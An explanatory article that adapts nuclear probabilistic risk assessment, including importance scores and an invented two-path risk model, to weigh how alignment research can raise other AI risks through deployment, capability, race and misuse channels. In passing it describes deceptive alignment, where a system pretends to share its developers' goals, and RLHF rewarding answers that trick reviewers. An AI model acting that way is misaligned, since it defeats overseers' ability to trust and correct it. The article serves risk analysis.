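# How successful alignment research can raise other AI risks, and how risk models could count the net effect

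## How risk models score the importance of alignment research

Alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as their developers and users intend. It includes training methods, tests for harmful or deceptive behaviour, and techniques for overseeing systems whose work people cannot easily check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best known of these training methods, people compare a language model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones.

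One reason to do alignment research is to make serious accidents less likely. But a system that behaves better is also more useful, and more use can bring its own risks. Whether an advance in alignment lowers total risk, and by how much, depends on the sizes of these effects. Engineers in other dangerous industries have a standard way of adding them up.

### From initiating event to top event

Probabilistic risk assessment is a method for estimating how often a complicated system will fail badly when such failures are too rare to count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first large application, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues recount in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), that study showed that analysts could break a catastrophe into smaller observable events, give each a probability and combine the probabilities through a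 logical structure. Analysts can therefore base much of the estimate on records of failed pumps and stuck valves, without needing a record of many meltdowns.

The calculation starts from an initiating event. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* defines this as an event, such as a loss of cooling water or outside power, that disturbs normal operation and requires a successful response. The outcome depends on whether the plant's protective systems work and whether its operators make mistakes. Each series of successes and failures is called an accident sequence. Analysts lay the sequences out in an event tree, which starts at the initiating event and branches wherever a system might work or fail.

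In a fault tree, the analyst works backward from the outcome to avoid, called the top event (damage to a reactor core, for instance), to the combinations of smaller faults that would produce it. Faults that must all occur sit under an AND gate, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. Faults that would each be enough alone sit under an OR gate, and their probabilities roughly add when they are rare.

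The last step is to put frequency, probability and harm together. A frequency has a unit, such as events per year, while a probability has none. In the procedure of the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts add up the probabilities of all the sequences that lead to the same outcome and multiply the sum by the frequency of the initiating event. Weighting the result by the size of the harm gives the risk:

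risk = frequency of the initiating event × probability that the failures follow × harm

The formula looks more exact than its results are. The NRC divides reactor assessments into three levels: the frequency of core damage, the amount of radioactive material that escapes, and the effects on health and the economy. Uncertainty grows at each level, because analysts understand the protective systems well but know less about the wind on the day of an accident. For each outcome, they report a range of possible frequencies rather than a single number.

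Researchers have begun to apply this vocabulary to AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) sketches an event tree whose initiating event is the public release, without sufficient safeguards, of a model that can devise highly convincing phishing schemes. The tree branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. The paper also treats an alignment method as a component that can break, like a valve. In its example, the component is RLHF, the fault is that training rewards answers that trick the human reviewers, and the result is a system that only appears to share its developers' goals.

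Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can identify in advance how a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues think this is a poor assumption for language models, which work in open-ended settings, reach decisions by opaque means and can make errors that look like correct answers. Demand for numerical risk estimates is growing nonetheless. Under the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models are to model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, but the Code doesn't define those methods.

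### Three importance scores

A reactor's risk model contains a great many events, and its operators cannot give them all the same attention. Importance scores put the events in order. The usual ones rest on a single piece of algebra, which Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, set out compactly. Take one event with probability X. Some accident sequences contain it and the others do not, so total risk is

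R = aX + b

where aX is the risk from the sequences that contain the event and b is the risk from all the rest. The coefficient a holds everything else that has to go wrong in the event's own sequences.

**Fussell-Vesely importance (FV)** is the fraction of total risk that comes from accident sequences containing the event:

FV = aX / (aX + b)

FV is also the share of the risk that would vanish if the event could never happen, so making an event with a high FV less likely could reduce the risk substantially. A related measure, risk reduction worth, is the ratio of the present risk to the risk that would remain without the event. It equals 1/(1 − FV), so it carries the same information.

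**Risk achievement worth (RAW)** is the factor by which total risk rises if the event is certain to happen:

RAW = (a + b) / (aX + b)

Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, recommended this score for maintenance and reliability assurance, and risk reduction worth for choosing improvements. A part that hardly ever fails contributes little to present risk, so improving it further gains little, but risk may rise a great deal if the part becomes less reliable.

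**Birnbaum importance** is the rate at which total risk changes with the event's probability, all others held fixed:

B = ∂R/∂X = a

Birnbaum's measure is the slope of the line R = aX + b, where R is the risk and X is the event's probability. It equals the risk when the event is certain minus the risk when the event is impossible. The measure does not depend on the event's own probability, so a part that fails constantly and one that almost never fails can get the same score. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, regard this as a possible weakness. They suggest using the measure to decide where to collect better data. Analysts can start from rough estimates, compute the scores, and then spend their time on the inputs to which the answer is most sensitive.

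An example from Laitonen and Niemelä shows how much the scores can differ. Water flows through a pump, a valve and a pipe, and the failure of any one of them stops the flow. The pump fails with probability 0.01, the valve with probability 0.0001 and the pipe with probability 0.00001. Nearly all the risk comes from the pump, so its FV is 0.989, while the pipe's is about 0.001. Yet RAW is about 99 and Birnbaum importance is 1 for all three, because the flow stops whichever part fails. An engineer choosing what to improve should therefore start with the pump, but one deciding what to inspect should include the pipe as well.

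American nuclear plants may relax special requirements on parts that matter little to safety, and guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, uses these scores to help identify those parts. A component is a candidate for the safety-significant class if its FV exceeds 0.005, if its RAW exceeds 2, or if the RAW for its failing together with similar components from a common cause exceeds 20. In one worked example, a valve has an FV of about 0.011, a RAW of 1.7 and a common-cause RAW of 54. The valve is a candidate because it exceeds the first and third thresholds, either of which would be enough.

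Birnbaum importance has a smaller role. Under NEI's later guidance on monitoring plant performance (NEI, 2013), if a safety system has several functions and none counts as risk-significant, the plant tracks the one with the highest Birnbaum value.

In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC's chairman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the choice of importance measures somewhat arbitrary and noted that the numerical thresholds differed from one application to another. The committee preferred to calculate a decision's effect on total risk directly where possible, and it saw the measures as one input to an expert panel's decision.

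### A small model of AI risk

The same arithmetic works for AI. The invented model below uses round numbers to keep the sums easy, and none of them are estimates.

Suppose there are N = 1,000 high-stakes deployments each year, meaning AI systems used in settings where a failure could matter. N represents deployment scale and serves as the initiating-event frequency. Two paths lead to the top event, a catastrophe.

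Along the misalignment path, a deployed system has a harmful misalignment with probability m = 0.01. Human or automated oversight misses it with probability d = 0.1, and a missed failure becomes catastrophic with probability h = 0.001. Along the misuse path, someone makes a serious attempt to misuse the system with probability u = 0.001, and the attempt succeeds catastrophically with probability s = 0.00025. Yearly risk is then

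R = N(m·d·h + u·s)

Each catastrophe counts as one unit of harm, so the products below need no harm factor, and R is the expected number of catastrophes per year. The misalignment path contributes 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.001, and the misuse path contributes 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.00025 = 0.00025. The total is R = 0.00125, or an average of one catastrophe every 800 years.

Each of the six letters is a risk parameter, a number the model uses to calculate total risk. A piece of alignment research is meant to lower one of these parameters, called its target parameter. The target is m for work on training better-behaved systems and d for work on catching bad behaviour.

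To score m, write the model in the form R = aX + b, with m as X. Then a = N·d·h = 0.1 and b, the whole of the misuse path, is 0.00025. FV is 0.001/0.00125 = 0.8. RAW is (0.1 + 0.00025)/0.00125, or about 80. Birnbaum importance is a itself, 0.1. The other probabilities work the same way:

| Risk parameter | Baseline | FV | RAW | Birnbaum importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m, harmful misalignment | 0.01 | 0.8 | 80.2 | 0.1 |
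| d, oversight misses it | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8.2 | 0.01 |
| h, missed failure becomes catastrophic | 0.001 | 0.8 | 800.2 | 1 |
| u, serious misuse attempt | 0.001 | 0.2 | 200.8 | 0.25 |
| s, attempt succeeds catastrophically | 0.00025 | 0.2 | 800.8 | 1 |

N has no row because it is a frequency, and a number of deployments per year cannot be "certain to happen." Its slope also has different units from the other slopes, and Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, warns against comparing the Birnbaum importance of a frequency with that of a probability. Laitonen and Niemelä leave initiating events out of their discussion for this reason.

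The parameters m and d have the same FV because they belong to the same accident sequence, so setting either to zero removes the whole misalignment path and 80 per cent of the risk. Their RAW scores differ by a factor of almost ten. The model would give about one catastrophe every ten years if every deployed system were harmfully misaligned, and about one every 98 years if oversight missed every misalignment. Laitonen and Niemelä derive a formula that accounts for the difference, RAW ≈ 1 + FV(1/X − 1), where X is the event's current probability. When FV is equal, the less likely event has the higher RAW because its probability has further to rise to reach certainty, and m is a tenth of d. In this invented example, systems' existing good behaviour does more to keep risk down than existing human oversight.

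The FV and RAW scores of all five probabilities would easily exceed the nuclear industry's thresholds. This is expected in a model with only two accident sequences, because each event contributes a large share of the total risk. The ranking of the scores is therefore more useful here than any cut-off.

Suppose that alignment researchers halve m, from 0.01 to 0.005, while every other parameter stays the same. The misalignment path falls from 0.001 to 0.0005 and the misuse path stays at 0.00025, so R drops by 40 per cent, from 0.00125 to 0.00075.

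FV gives the same answer without recalculating R, since 0.8 times one half is 0.4. This works because R is linear in m, so removing any fraction of m removes the same fraction of the risk from the misalignment path. Borgonovo points out that ranking events by FV assumes that every probability changes by the same proportion, while ranking them by Birnbaum importance assumes the same absolute change. FV is therefore the natural score for a research programme that hopes to halve a failure rate.

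It would also be a natural guide for dividing funding. Halving d would cut total risk by 40 per cent too, while halving u would cut it by only 10 per cent. If each of these projects cost the same and had the same chance of success, alignment and oversight would rank joint first, and preventing misuse attempts would rank far below them. Perfect alignment would still leave the 0.00025 risk from misuse, but it would remove more risk than any project that lowered u or s.

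The ranking depends on changing one number while holding the others constant. Haugen and Rausand state this condition for Birnbaum importance, where the analyst takes a derivative and assumes that all the other probabilities are constant. The 40 per cent figure depends on the same assumption, and on N staying constant too. But N, d, h, u and s may change when researchers halve m.

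## What a capability side effect is and how it can be measured

A capability side effect is a change in a risk parameter that alignment research did not target, caused by the research making AI more capable, more usable, or more attractive to deploy or race for. Suppose researchers lower m, the probability that a deployed system is harmfully misaligned, and companies respond by running more systems. The rise in N, the number of deployments, is a capability side effect. So is a rise in s, the probability that an attempt at misuse succeeds catastrophically, if the same research made the systems more useful to criminals.

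A change counts as a side effect only if the research caused it. N may grow by 30 per cent in the year that m halves, but if cheaper computing would have raised it by 20 per cent anyway, only the remaining 10 percentage points are a side effect. Side effects can also be beneficial. A more capable system may be better at checking the work of other systems, which would lower d, the probability that oversight misses a misalignment.

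*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) introduced a narrower term, "capabilities externalities", for gains in general capabilities that come with an improvement on a safety metric. These capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks and the ability to reason and make decisions. A capabilities externality is a change in the AI system, while a side effect, as the term is used here, is a change in the numbers of a risk model. Either can occur without the other. A method that adds nothing to a system's abilities may still lead a hospital to install the system, and a system may get better at translating poetry without changing any risk parameter.

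### Five channels

The table lists five ways alignment research could change the other parameters of the illustrative model. In that model, h is the probability that a missed failure becomes catastrophic and u is the probability of a serious misuse attempt.

| Channel | Mechanism | Parameters it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The technique makes the model itself better at tasks | h and s rise; d may move either way |
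| Later research | The technique, or the code and findings behind it, speeds up further capability research | h, s and N rise sooner |
| Deployment | Better-behaved systems suit more customers and more uses | N rises |
| Race pressure | Rivals see more to gain from hurrying, or less to fear | d rises, N rises sooner, and m may rise again |
| Obedience | Systems more reliably do what the person in control wants | s rises, and u may follow |

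The capability side effect is easiest to see where researchers train models on human preferences. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that users prefer smarter models, so training a model to satisfy preferences about summaries or code can make it more intelligent. They see a similar problem with truthfulness. It combines honesty and calibration (knowing how sure to be) with accuracy, which capability researchers already work on.

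The illustrative model covers a single year, so it can represent faster research only if its parameters are dated. Values of h and s that would have applied in 2030 might then apply in 2029. The harm from this depends on whether the work that lowers m and d also arrives a year earlier.

Race pressure can shrink the gain on the target, because a developer in a hurry may skip some of the training or testing that kept m low. This reduction is not a side effect under the definition, but the net risk change has to include it.

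Obedience needs its own row because it can change while capability stays the same. A model may contain enough chemistry knowledge to be dangerous but drift off topic or misinterpret instructions. Training that fixes these problems adds no chemistry knowledge, but it lets users draw on more of the knowledge already there.

### The alignment tax, failed safeguards and dual use

The alignment tax is the performance, money or time lost by making a system aligned. Adversarial training, a related safety method, has similar drawbacks. Developers train an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it, which makes it harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures and considerably more expensive to train. According to Hendrycks and Mazeika, most image classifiers in practical use are trained without this method. The tax is negative when alignment improves performance, as can happen with RLHF.

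The developer bears the tax, whereas side effects change the risk to everyone. A negative tax makes side effects likely, since the developer gets a better product and a commercial reason to sell more of it. That commercial reason is also the main argument for seeking such methods, because companies will adopt them without a regulator's prompting. Side effects can also occur when the tax is positive. For example, a model trained to refuse risky requests may score worse on standard tests but still be the first that a bank will connect to its accounts, which would raise N.

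The size of the tax also depends on how developers apply a technique. Software that makes an AI agent consider the consequences of an action before taking it could check for harm to people, for lost profit or for both. For a developer who checks only for harm, the tax is a little extra computing time, but a competitor can use almost the same code just to make the agent more effective.

A safeguard that fails does not in itself have a side effect, because it leaves the target parameter where it was. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) note in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a tiny amount of further training can overwrite the behaviour that feedback training instils. If m goes back to 0.01 as a result, the research has achieved less than hoped, but no other parameter has changed. Side effects follow only if people act on their trust in the safeguard, for example by deploying more systems, so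 that N rises even though m is no lower than before.

"Dual use" usually describes a technology that someone can divert from a good purpose to a bad one. The obedience channel is dual use in this sense. Wider deployment and faster racing can happen even when everyone uses a technique as its inventors intended and nobody means harm.

### Protective technology first

Differential technological development is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones. He gives priority to slowing technologies that threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, and to speeding up those that protect against such threats. The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them eventually arrive.

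Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the idea within AI research by asking researchers to measure how much a method improves both a safety metric and rough indicators of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Their example of differential progress is anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection well beyond what accuracy alone would predict.

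Some researchers object that they must advance reasoning and similar abilities to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are already plenty of open safety problems, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to supply the capabilities. This reply has some force, but it also weakens the case for worrying about capability side effects. If the rest of the field would soon have made the same advance, a safety team that makes it first brings it forward only a little, so the side effect is small.

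They describe the goal as a better "safety-capabilities ratio". This is a sensible aim, but achieving it doesn't guarantee a reduction in risk. A method might raise a safety score by 20 per cent and a capability score by 10 per cent, and total risk could still rise if the safety score is only weakly related to m and the capability score is strongly related to s.

### Asking the researchers

One way to look for side effects is to ask the people who do the work. Hendrycks and Mazeika drew up a questionnaire of 15 questions, the "x-risk sheet", for researchers to attach to their papers. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.) Most of the first eight questions cover how the work is supposed to reduce risk and how fragile its results are. Six more deal with the balance between safety and capabilities:

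- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
- In what way does it hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks?
- Does it advance tasks that capability researchers already study?
- Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning or helpfulness?
- Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict how well people do at the task?
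- Does it advance safety along with, or as a result of, advancing other capabilities?

The last question is for clarifications and doubts. An earlier question is whether the approach strongly trades off against capability or economic value, since a method that does may not survive competition without firm regulation. A large alignment tax and a large capability gain therefore both count against a method, so the sheet favours work that leaves capability roughly unchanged.

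Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five existing papers. One introduced Neural Cleanse, a method for finding and removing trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a neural network. They wrote that highly reliable removal tools could increase armed forces' trust in AI and so make AI weapons more likely. But they expected strong incentives to build such weapons anyway, and judged that the work reduced risk overall. They noted a more mundane drawback for a set of text games that test whether AI agents behave morally. The researchers had modified a widely used software library to generate text more efficiently so that their experiments would run faster.

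"Representation Engineering" includes a completed sheet for its own method. The method finds the patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them to change a model's behaviour. According to the sheet, this nudges a fixed model and so does not broadly improve general capabilities. The sheet also lists a risk that people might become less concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share its developers' goals until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. Developers or countries might then race harder. This side effect works through race pressure and needs no gain in capability, although the paper also reports that training a model for honesty in this way raised its accuracy on standard question-answering tests.

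Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, studied RLHF with human teachers who know more about some parts of a task than others. In their sheet, they wrote that better learning from feedback could speed up capability gains and hasten existential risk. They added that it could let more people use advanced AI for antisocial purposes by reducing the expertise needed to train a model. They expected progress to reduce existential risk on balance but said they were uncertain. They thought the details of their project were unlikely to outweigh a reader's existing view of the whole line of research.

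Together, these answers touch on all five channels, including some that no test of a model's abilities would reveal. But authors are judging their own work and have reasons to judge it favourably. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites an analysis of the impact statements that the NeurIPS machine-learning conference required in 2020, which found that most authors engaged superficially and focused on the positive effects. The sheets also don't estimate the size of any effect, so from an answer like "may encourage racing", a risk modeller can learn which parameter to look at but not how far to move it.

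### Correlating safety tests with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, took a statistical approach. Their title is their word for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) mostly track general capability, and they proceeded in four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects, and put each benchmark on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
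2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation.
3. They gave each model a capabilities score, which is its position along that combination.
4. They ran the same models on safety benchmarks, arranged so that a higher score always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. This measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for identical order to −1 for reverse order.

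For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. Ren and colleagues called anything below 0.4 low.

| Safety benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
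| MT-Bench | Gives better answers in conversation | 0.787 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins more votes from users | 0.621 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 0.285 |
| GCG attacks | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.284 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Seeks less power in text games | −0.461 |
| Sycophancy | Less often repeats the user's own opinion | −0.668 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Knows less that would help an attacker | −0.860 |

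QuALITY is among the safety benchmarks because researchers use it in experiments on scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily judge. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena test alignment with human preferences. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability.

How researchers define a measure can matter more than its subject. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration. One, the Brier score, combines two quantities:

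Brier score = E[(p(c) − c)²] + E[p(c)(1 − p(c))]

Here c is the model's confidence in an answer, p(c) is the fraction of answers at that confidence that are correct, and E is an average. The first term is the calibration error. The second shrinks as the model gets more answers right, even if its calibration does not improve. Among chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.955 for the Brier score but only 0.201 for the square root of the first term.

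These figures show which tests are poor evidence of progress on safety, but they cannot show that alignment research causes capability gains. A developer who trains a larger model with more computing power will usually raise both its capability score and its TruthfulQA score, even without any alignment research. Training compute alone correlated with TruthfulQA at 0.831, which fits that explanation. A comparison across 26 different models cannot show whether a method that improves TruthfulQA in a model of fixed size also adds to its general capability.

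A low correlation with capability does not prove that a safety improvement is harmless either. For example, resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, does not rise with capability, but a method that improved it might lead companies to deploy many more systems. The correlations can also change over time. ANLI, a language test built from examples that fooled the best models of its day, may once have measured something distinct from capability, but among the models in this study its correlation with capability was 0.815.

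To measure the capability channel properly, researchers need to train otherwise identical models with and without the method and test both for safety and capability. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one version, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the text, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well. They then gave the models scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option.

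The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45 per cent of the time and the altered model 9 per cent. On scenarios for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent. Much of the improvement remained after later training. Average performance on seven capability benchmarks dropped by 2 to 4 percentage points, which the researchers call a safety tax. Some of that drop may be chance, since they could not afford to repeat the training runs.

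Capability went slightly down, so on this evidence the method has no harmful side effect through the capability channel. The experiment could not measure the other channels. Tice and colleagues recommend the method partly because developers can easily add it to their existing training, but the better behaviour it produces also makes systems easier to sell. They also acknowledge that people with bad values could use any technique for shaping a model's values. Adding the documents only in the last 1 per cent of the base model's training gave nearly the same final misalignment rate as adding them throughout (15 per cent against 13), so someone who already has a base model could give it different values without starting again.

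### Removing a dangerous capability

Some safety work aims to make a model less capable. In a hypothetical example, a company removes cyberattack material from a new model's training data to limit misuse. The model scores 80 per cent on a hacking test, instead of the 90 per cent it would have scored without the filtering. The company's previous model scored 30 per cent.

The 10-point drop is a change in capability but not a capability side effect, because s is the target parameter and a fall in s is the intended result. Side effects would be changes elsewhere. For example, the company might release a model more widely because it considers the model safer, which would raise N, or people who defend computer networks might find the model less helpful.

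General progress caused the rise from 30 to 80 per cent despite the filtering, so the rise isn't a side effect of the filtering either. The WMDP result in the table suggests that more capable models usually know more that would help an attacker. An analyst who compared the old model with the new one would see s rising and might blame the safeguard. The right comparison is between the new model and an unfiltered version of it.

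### Alignment as an aid to misuse

People who want to misuse an AI system need it to do what they want. A badly misaligned system would be dangerous for other reasons, but nobody could rely on it to carry out a long and complicated plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung start from this point to ask whether alignment lowers the risk of one catastrophe while raising the risk of another. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that surpass people at virtually all intellectual work, but they think a milder form of the tradeoff may exist for current systems.

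Friederich argued earlier that the tradeoff follows from the meaning of "alignment", because a fully aligned system does what its operators want, including harm if they want it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because they think whether the tradeoff follows depends on whose goals the system shares. A system aligned with one company's managers could hurt everyone else, but one aligned with every being whose interests count morally would, in principle, leave no one outside that group to be hurt.

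They also point out that alignment comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but still be of little use to a would-be dictator. Or its operators might have enough control over it for one catastrophic misuse but too little to prevent a takeover. Alignment can also be static, meaning the system shares its operators' present goals, or dynamic, meaning it keeps up as their goals change. Dynamic alignment protects better against a system drifting away from its operators, but it also gives them more scope for long and sophisticated misuse.

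Whether real techniques raise the risk of misuse is therefore an empirical question, and much depends on who can apply them. Anyone who can send a model prompts can attempt a jailbreak. Retraining a model with human feedback requires at least permission to fine-tune it. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, which for now only its developers have, unless they publish the weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) or someone steals them. In each case the technique works for whatever goals the person has. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which describes a method for training a model on AI feedback guided by written principles, acknowledges that the method makes harmful systems easier to train.

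Training for harmlessness has the opposite effect, because it teaches models to refuse. To include both effects in the illustrative model, let s = k·c, where k is the probability that a system is able to carry out a catastrophic request and c is the probability that it complies. With k = 0.0005 and c = 0.5, s has its baseline value of 0.00025. Suppose a round of alignment training makes the system more useful, raising k to 0.00075, and also more inclined to refuse. If c falls to one third, s is unchanged, but if c falls only to 0.4, s rises to 0.0003. Whether the training raises or lowers s therefore depends on how reliably the system refuses, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no compelling reason to expect that developers will be able to prevent misuse effectively.

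They conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably do increase the chance of a misuse catastrophe, though they call the matter necessarily speculative. That caveat seems fair, because they argue from how the techniques work and from the record of jailbreaks, and don't estimate how much s changes. They are more hopeful about robustness research, which is meant to keep a system's behaviour stable under attack and has no equally direct path to misuse. They also favour measures such as outside risk assessments before deployment and clear liability for harm, which could reduce both risks.

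Ball and Hackemann describe misuse that has already happened at every stage of building a model. They define misuse narrowly, as uses that violate internationally recognised human rights or serve a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users. Chinese companies filter politically sensitive material out of training data. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In the United States, Elon Musk had his company's chatbot Grok adjusted to reflect his political views, apparently by changing its system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Changing a system prompt takes almost no computing power and little expertise.

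These cases fit the obedience channel, but the size of the side effect is hard to judge. Ball and Hackemann concede that governments have other ways to censor AI and could ban a model outright, as China has done with Western ones. The side effect is only the extra censorship or manipulation that better alignment methods make possible, such as by a chatbot that answers most questions well and distorts a few. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, because they expect unaligned systems to do serious harm. They call for independent audits and competition among many models.

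The illustrative model also leaves out censorship, because it counts only catastrophes. A government could use aligned chatbots to mislead a whole population for years without changing R. To count that harm, an analyst would have to add a third path and decide how many years of it are as bad as one catastrophe.

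## Why scores for one parameter at a time miss side effects

Each standard importance score is calculated by changing one number in the risk model and holding the rest fixed. This is reasonable for a reactor pump, because installing a better one doesn't usually lead owners to build more reactors. But a successful piece of alignment research may change four or five parameters at once.

### Partial and total change

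Let q stand for the amount of progress on some line of alignment research. Suppose this progress affects m (harmful misalignment), N (deployments per year), h (a missed failure becomes catastrophic) and s (a misuse attempt succeeds catastrophically). Total risk then changes at the rate

dR/dq = (∂R/∂m)(dm/dq) + (∂R/∂N)(dN/dq) + (∂R/∂h)(dh/dq) + (∂R/∂s)(ds/dq)

This sum is a total derivative, so if d (oversight misses the misalignment) and u (a serious misuse attempt) also respond, it needs a term for each.

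Each term multiplies a partial derivative, the slope of risk with respect to one parameter while the others stay fixed, by the rate at which that parameter changes as the research advances. The term for m is the intended effect. Its slope is the Birnbaum importance of 0.1, and dm/dq is negative because the research works. The other terms are capability side effects, which an importance score for m does not measure. They are positive if progress leads to more deployments or more dangerous systems.

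The same sum is easier to use in percentages. For small changes in the baseline model,

ΔR/R ≈ 0.8(Δm/m + Δd/d + Δh/h) + 0.2(Δu/u + Δs/s) + ΔN/N

where Δ means "the change in". The weights 0.8 and 0.2 are the FV scores. N has a weight of 1 because every accident sequence in the model begins with a deployment. FV therefore still has a use here, as the weight on each change.

The risk model supplies the weights, but an analyst has to estimate the changes from other evidence. For example, a fault tree doesn't show how many more AI systems banks and hospitals will install once m has fallen, so the analyst needs evidence about customers, rival developers and the systems' abilities.

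Nuclear analysts face a milder form of this problem. Borgonovo notes that when events depend on one another, an analyst who treats one as certain should also adjust the probabilities of the others. He quotes C. L. Smith's advice that a thorough calculation of a failed component's effect should include finding the other events it affects, judging whether operators could recover the component, and looking for changes in common-cause failures and initiating-event frequencies. Standard software usually skips these steps and only sets the failed component's probability to 1. In the AI model, N is the initiating-event frequency, so updating it would follow careful nuclear practice.

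### Two research directions compared

Suppose a funder has to choose between two research directions. Direction A is training work that halves m. The better-behaved systems are also more capable and easier to sell, so N rises by 50 per cent, and h and s rise by 20 per cent each. Direction B is oversight work that cuts d by 30 per cent. It also makes customers slightly more willing to use AI, so N rises by 5 per cent. All these figures are invented, like the baseline.

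| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Target parameter | m falls from 0.01 to 0.005 | d falls from 0.1 to 0.07 |
| Side effects | N rises to 1,500, h to 0.0012, s to 0.0003 | N rises to 1,050 |
| FV of the target | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| RAW of the target | 80.2 | 8.2 |
| Birnbaum importance of the target | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Change in R if only the target moves | −40% | −24% |
| Net risk change | +8% | −20% |

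The two targets have the same FV, while RAW and Birnbaum importance are about ten times higher for m. Multiplying FV by the planned cut gives 40 per cent for A and 24 per cent for B. A funder who relied on any of these scores would have no reason to choose B, even though A raises the risk from 0.00125 to 0.00135 catastrophes a year and B lowers it to just under 0.001.

The reversal happens because the changes affect the two paths to catastrophe differently. In direction A, they multiply the risk on the misalignment path by 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 0.9, so that risk falls by only 10 per cent even though m is halved. They multiply the risk on the misuse path, which doesn't depend on m, by 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8. Since misalignment made up 80 per cent of the original risk and misuse 20 per cent, the new total is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 1.08 times the old one.

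No single side effect cancels A's benefit. With only the lower m and the higher N, R would be 0.001125, still 10 per cent below the baseline. The rise in h takes it to 0.001275 and the rise in s to 0.00135. An analyst who counted wider deployment but not capability would still have approved direction A.

The ranking also depends on the assumed effect sizes. If A's only side effect were the same 5 per cent rise in N as B's, A would cut risk by 37 per cent and easily be the better choice. The example shows only that the scores are not enough to choose between A and B. It is not evidence that oversight research is better than training research.

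The percentage formula is inaccurate for changes as large as A's. It predicts a rise in R of −40 + 50 + 16 + 4 = 30 per cent, but the true rise is 8 per cent. The formula calculates the effect of each change as if the others had not happened, but a 50 per cent rise in N does less harm once m has halved. For large changes, the analyst should put all the new values into the model and recalculate R.

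Under Direction A, any later failure of the training would also increase R more, because the Birnbaum importance of m, which is N·d·h, rises from 0.1 to 0.18. If the training stopped working and m returned to 0.01 while the other parameters stayed at their new values, R would be 0.00225, 80 per cent above the original baseline.

An improvement can change scores in confusing ways. Laitonen and Niemelä added a second pump and valve to their simple water line, in parallel with the first pair. The system's failure probability fell from about 0.01 to 0.00002. The pipe had not changed, but its FV rose from about 0.001 to 0.474 and its RAW from 99 to 47,400, because the other risks had shrunk. They recommend tracking each event's Birnbaum importance together with its own probability, both of which stayed the same for the pipe. This makes a change easier to interpret, but only if someone has included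 it in the model.

### Scoring the number of deployments

N raises risk in direction A more than h and s do, but RAW has no meaning for a frequency. RAW sets a probability to 1, and setting N to 1 would mean one deployment a year. R would then fall to 0.00000125 and the "RAW" of N would be 0.001, wrongly implying that widespread deployment would cut risk to a thousandth of its current level. The analyst could set N to some large number instead, but the score would then depend on the number chosen.

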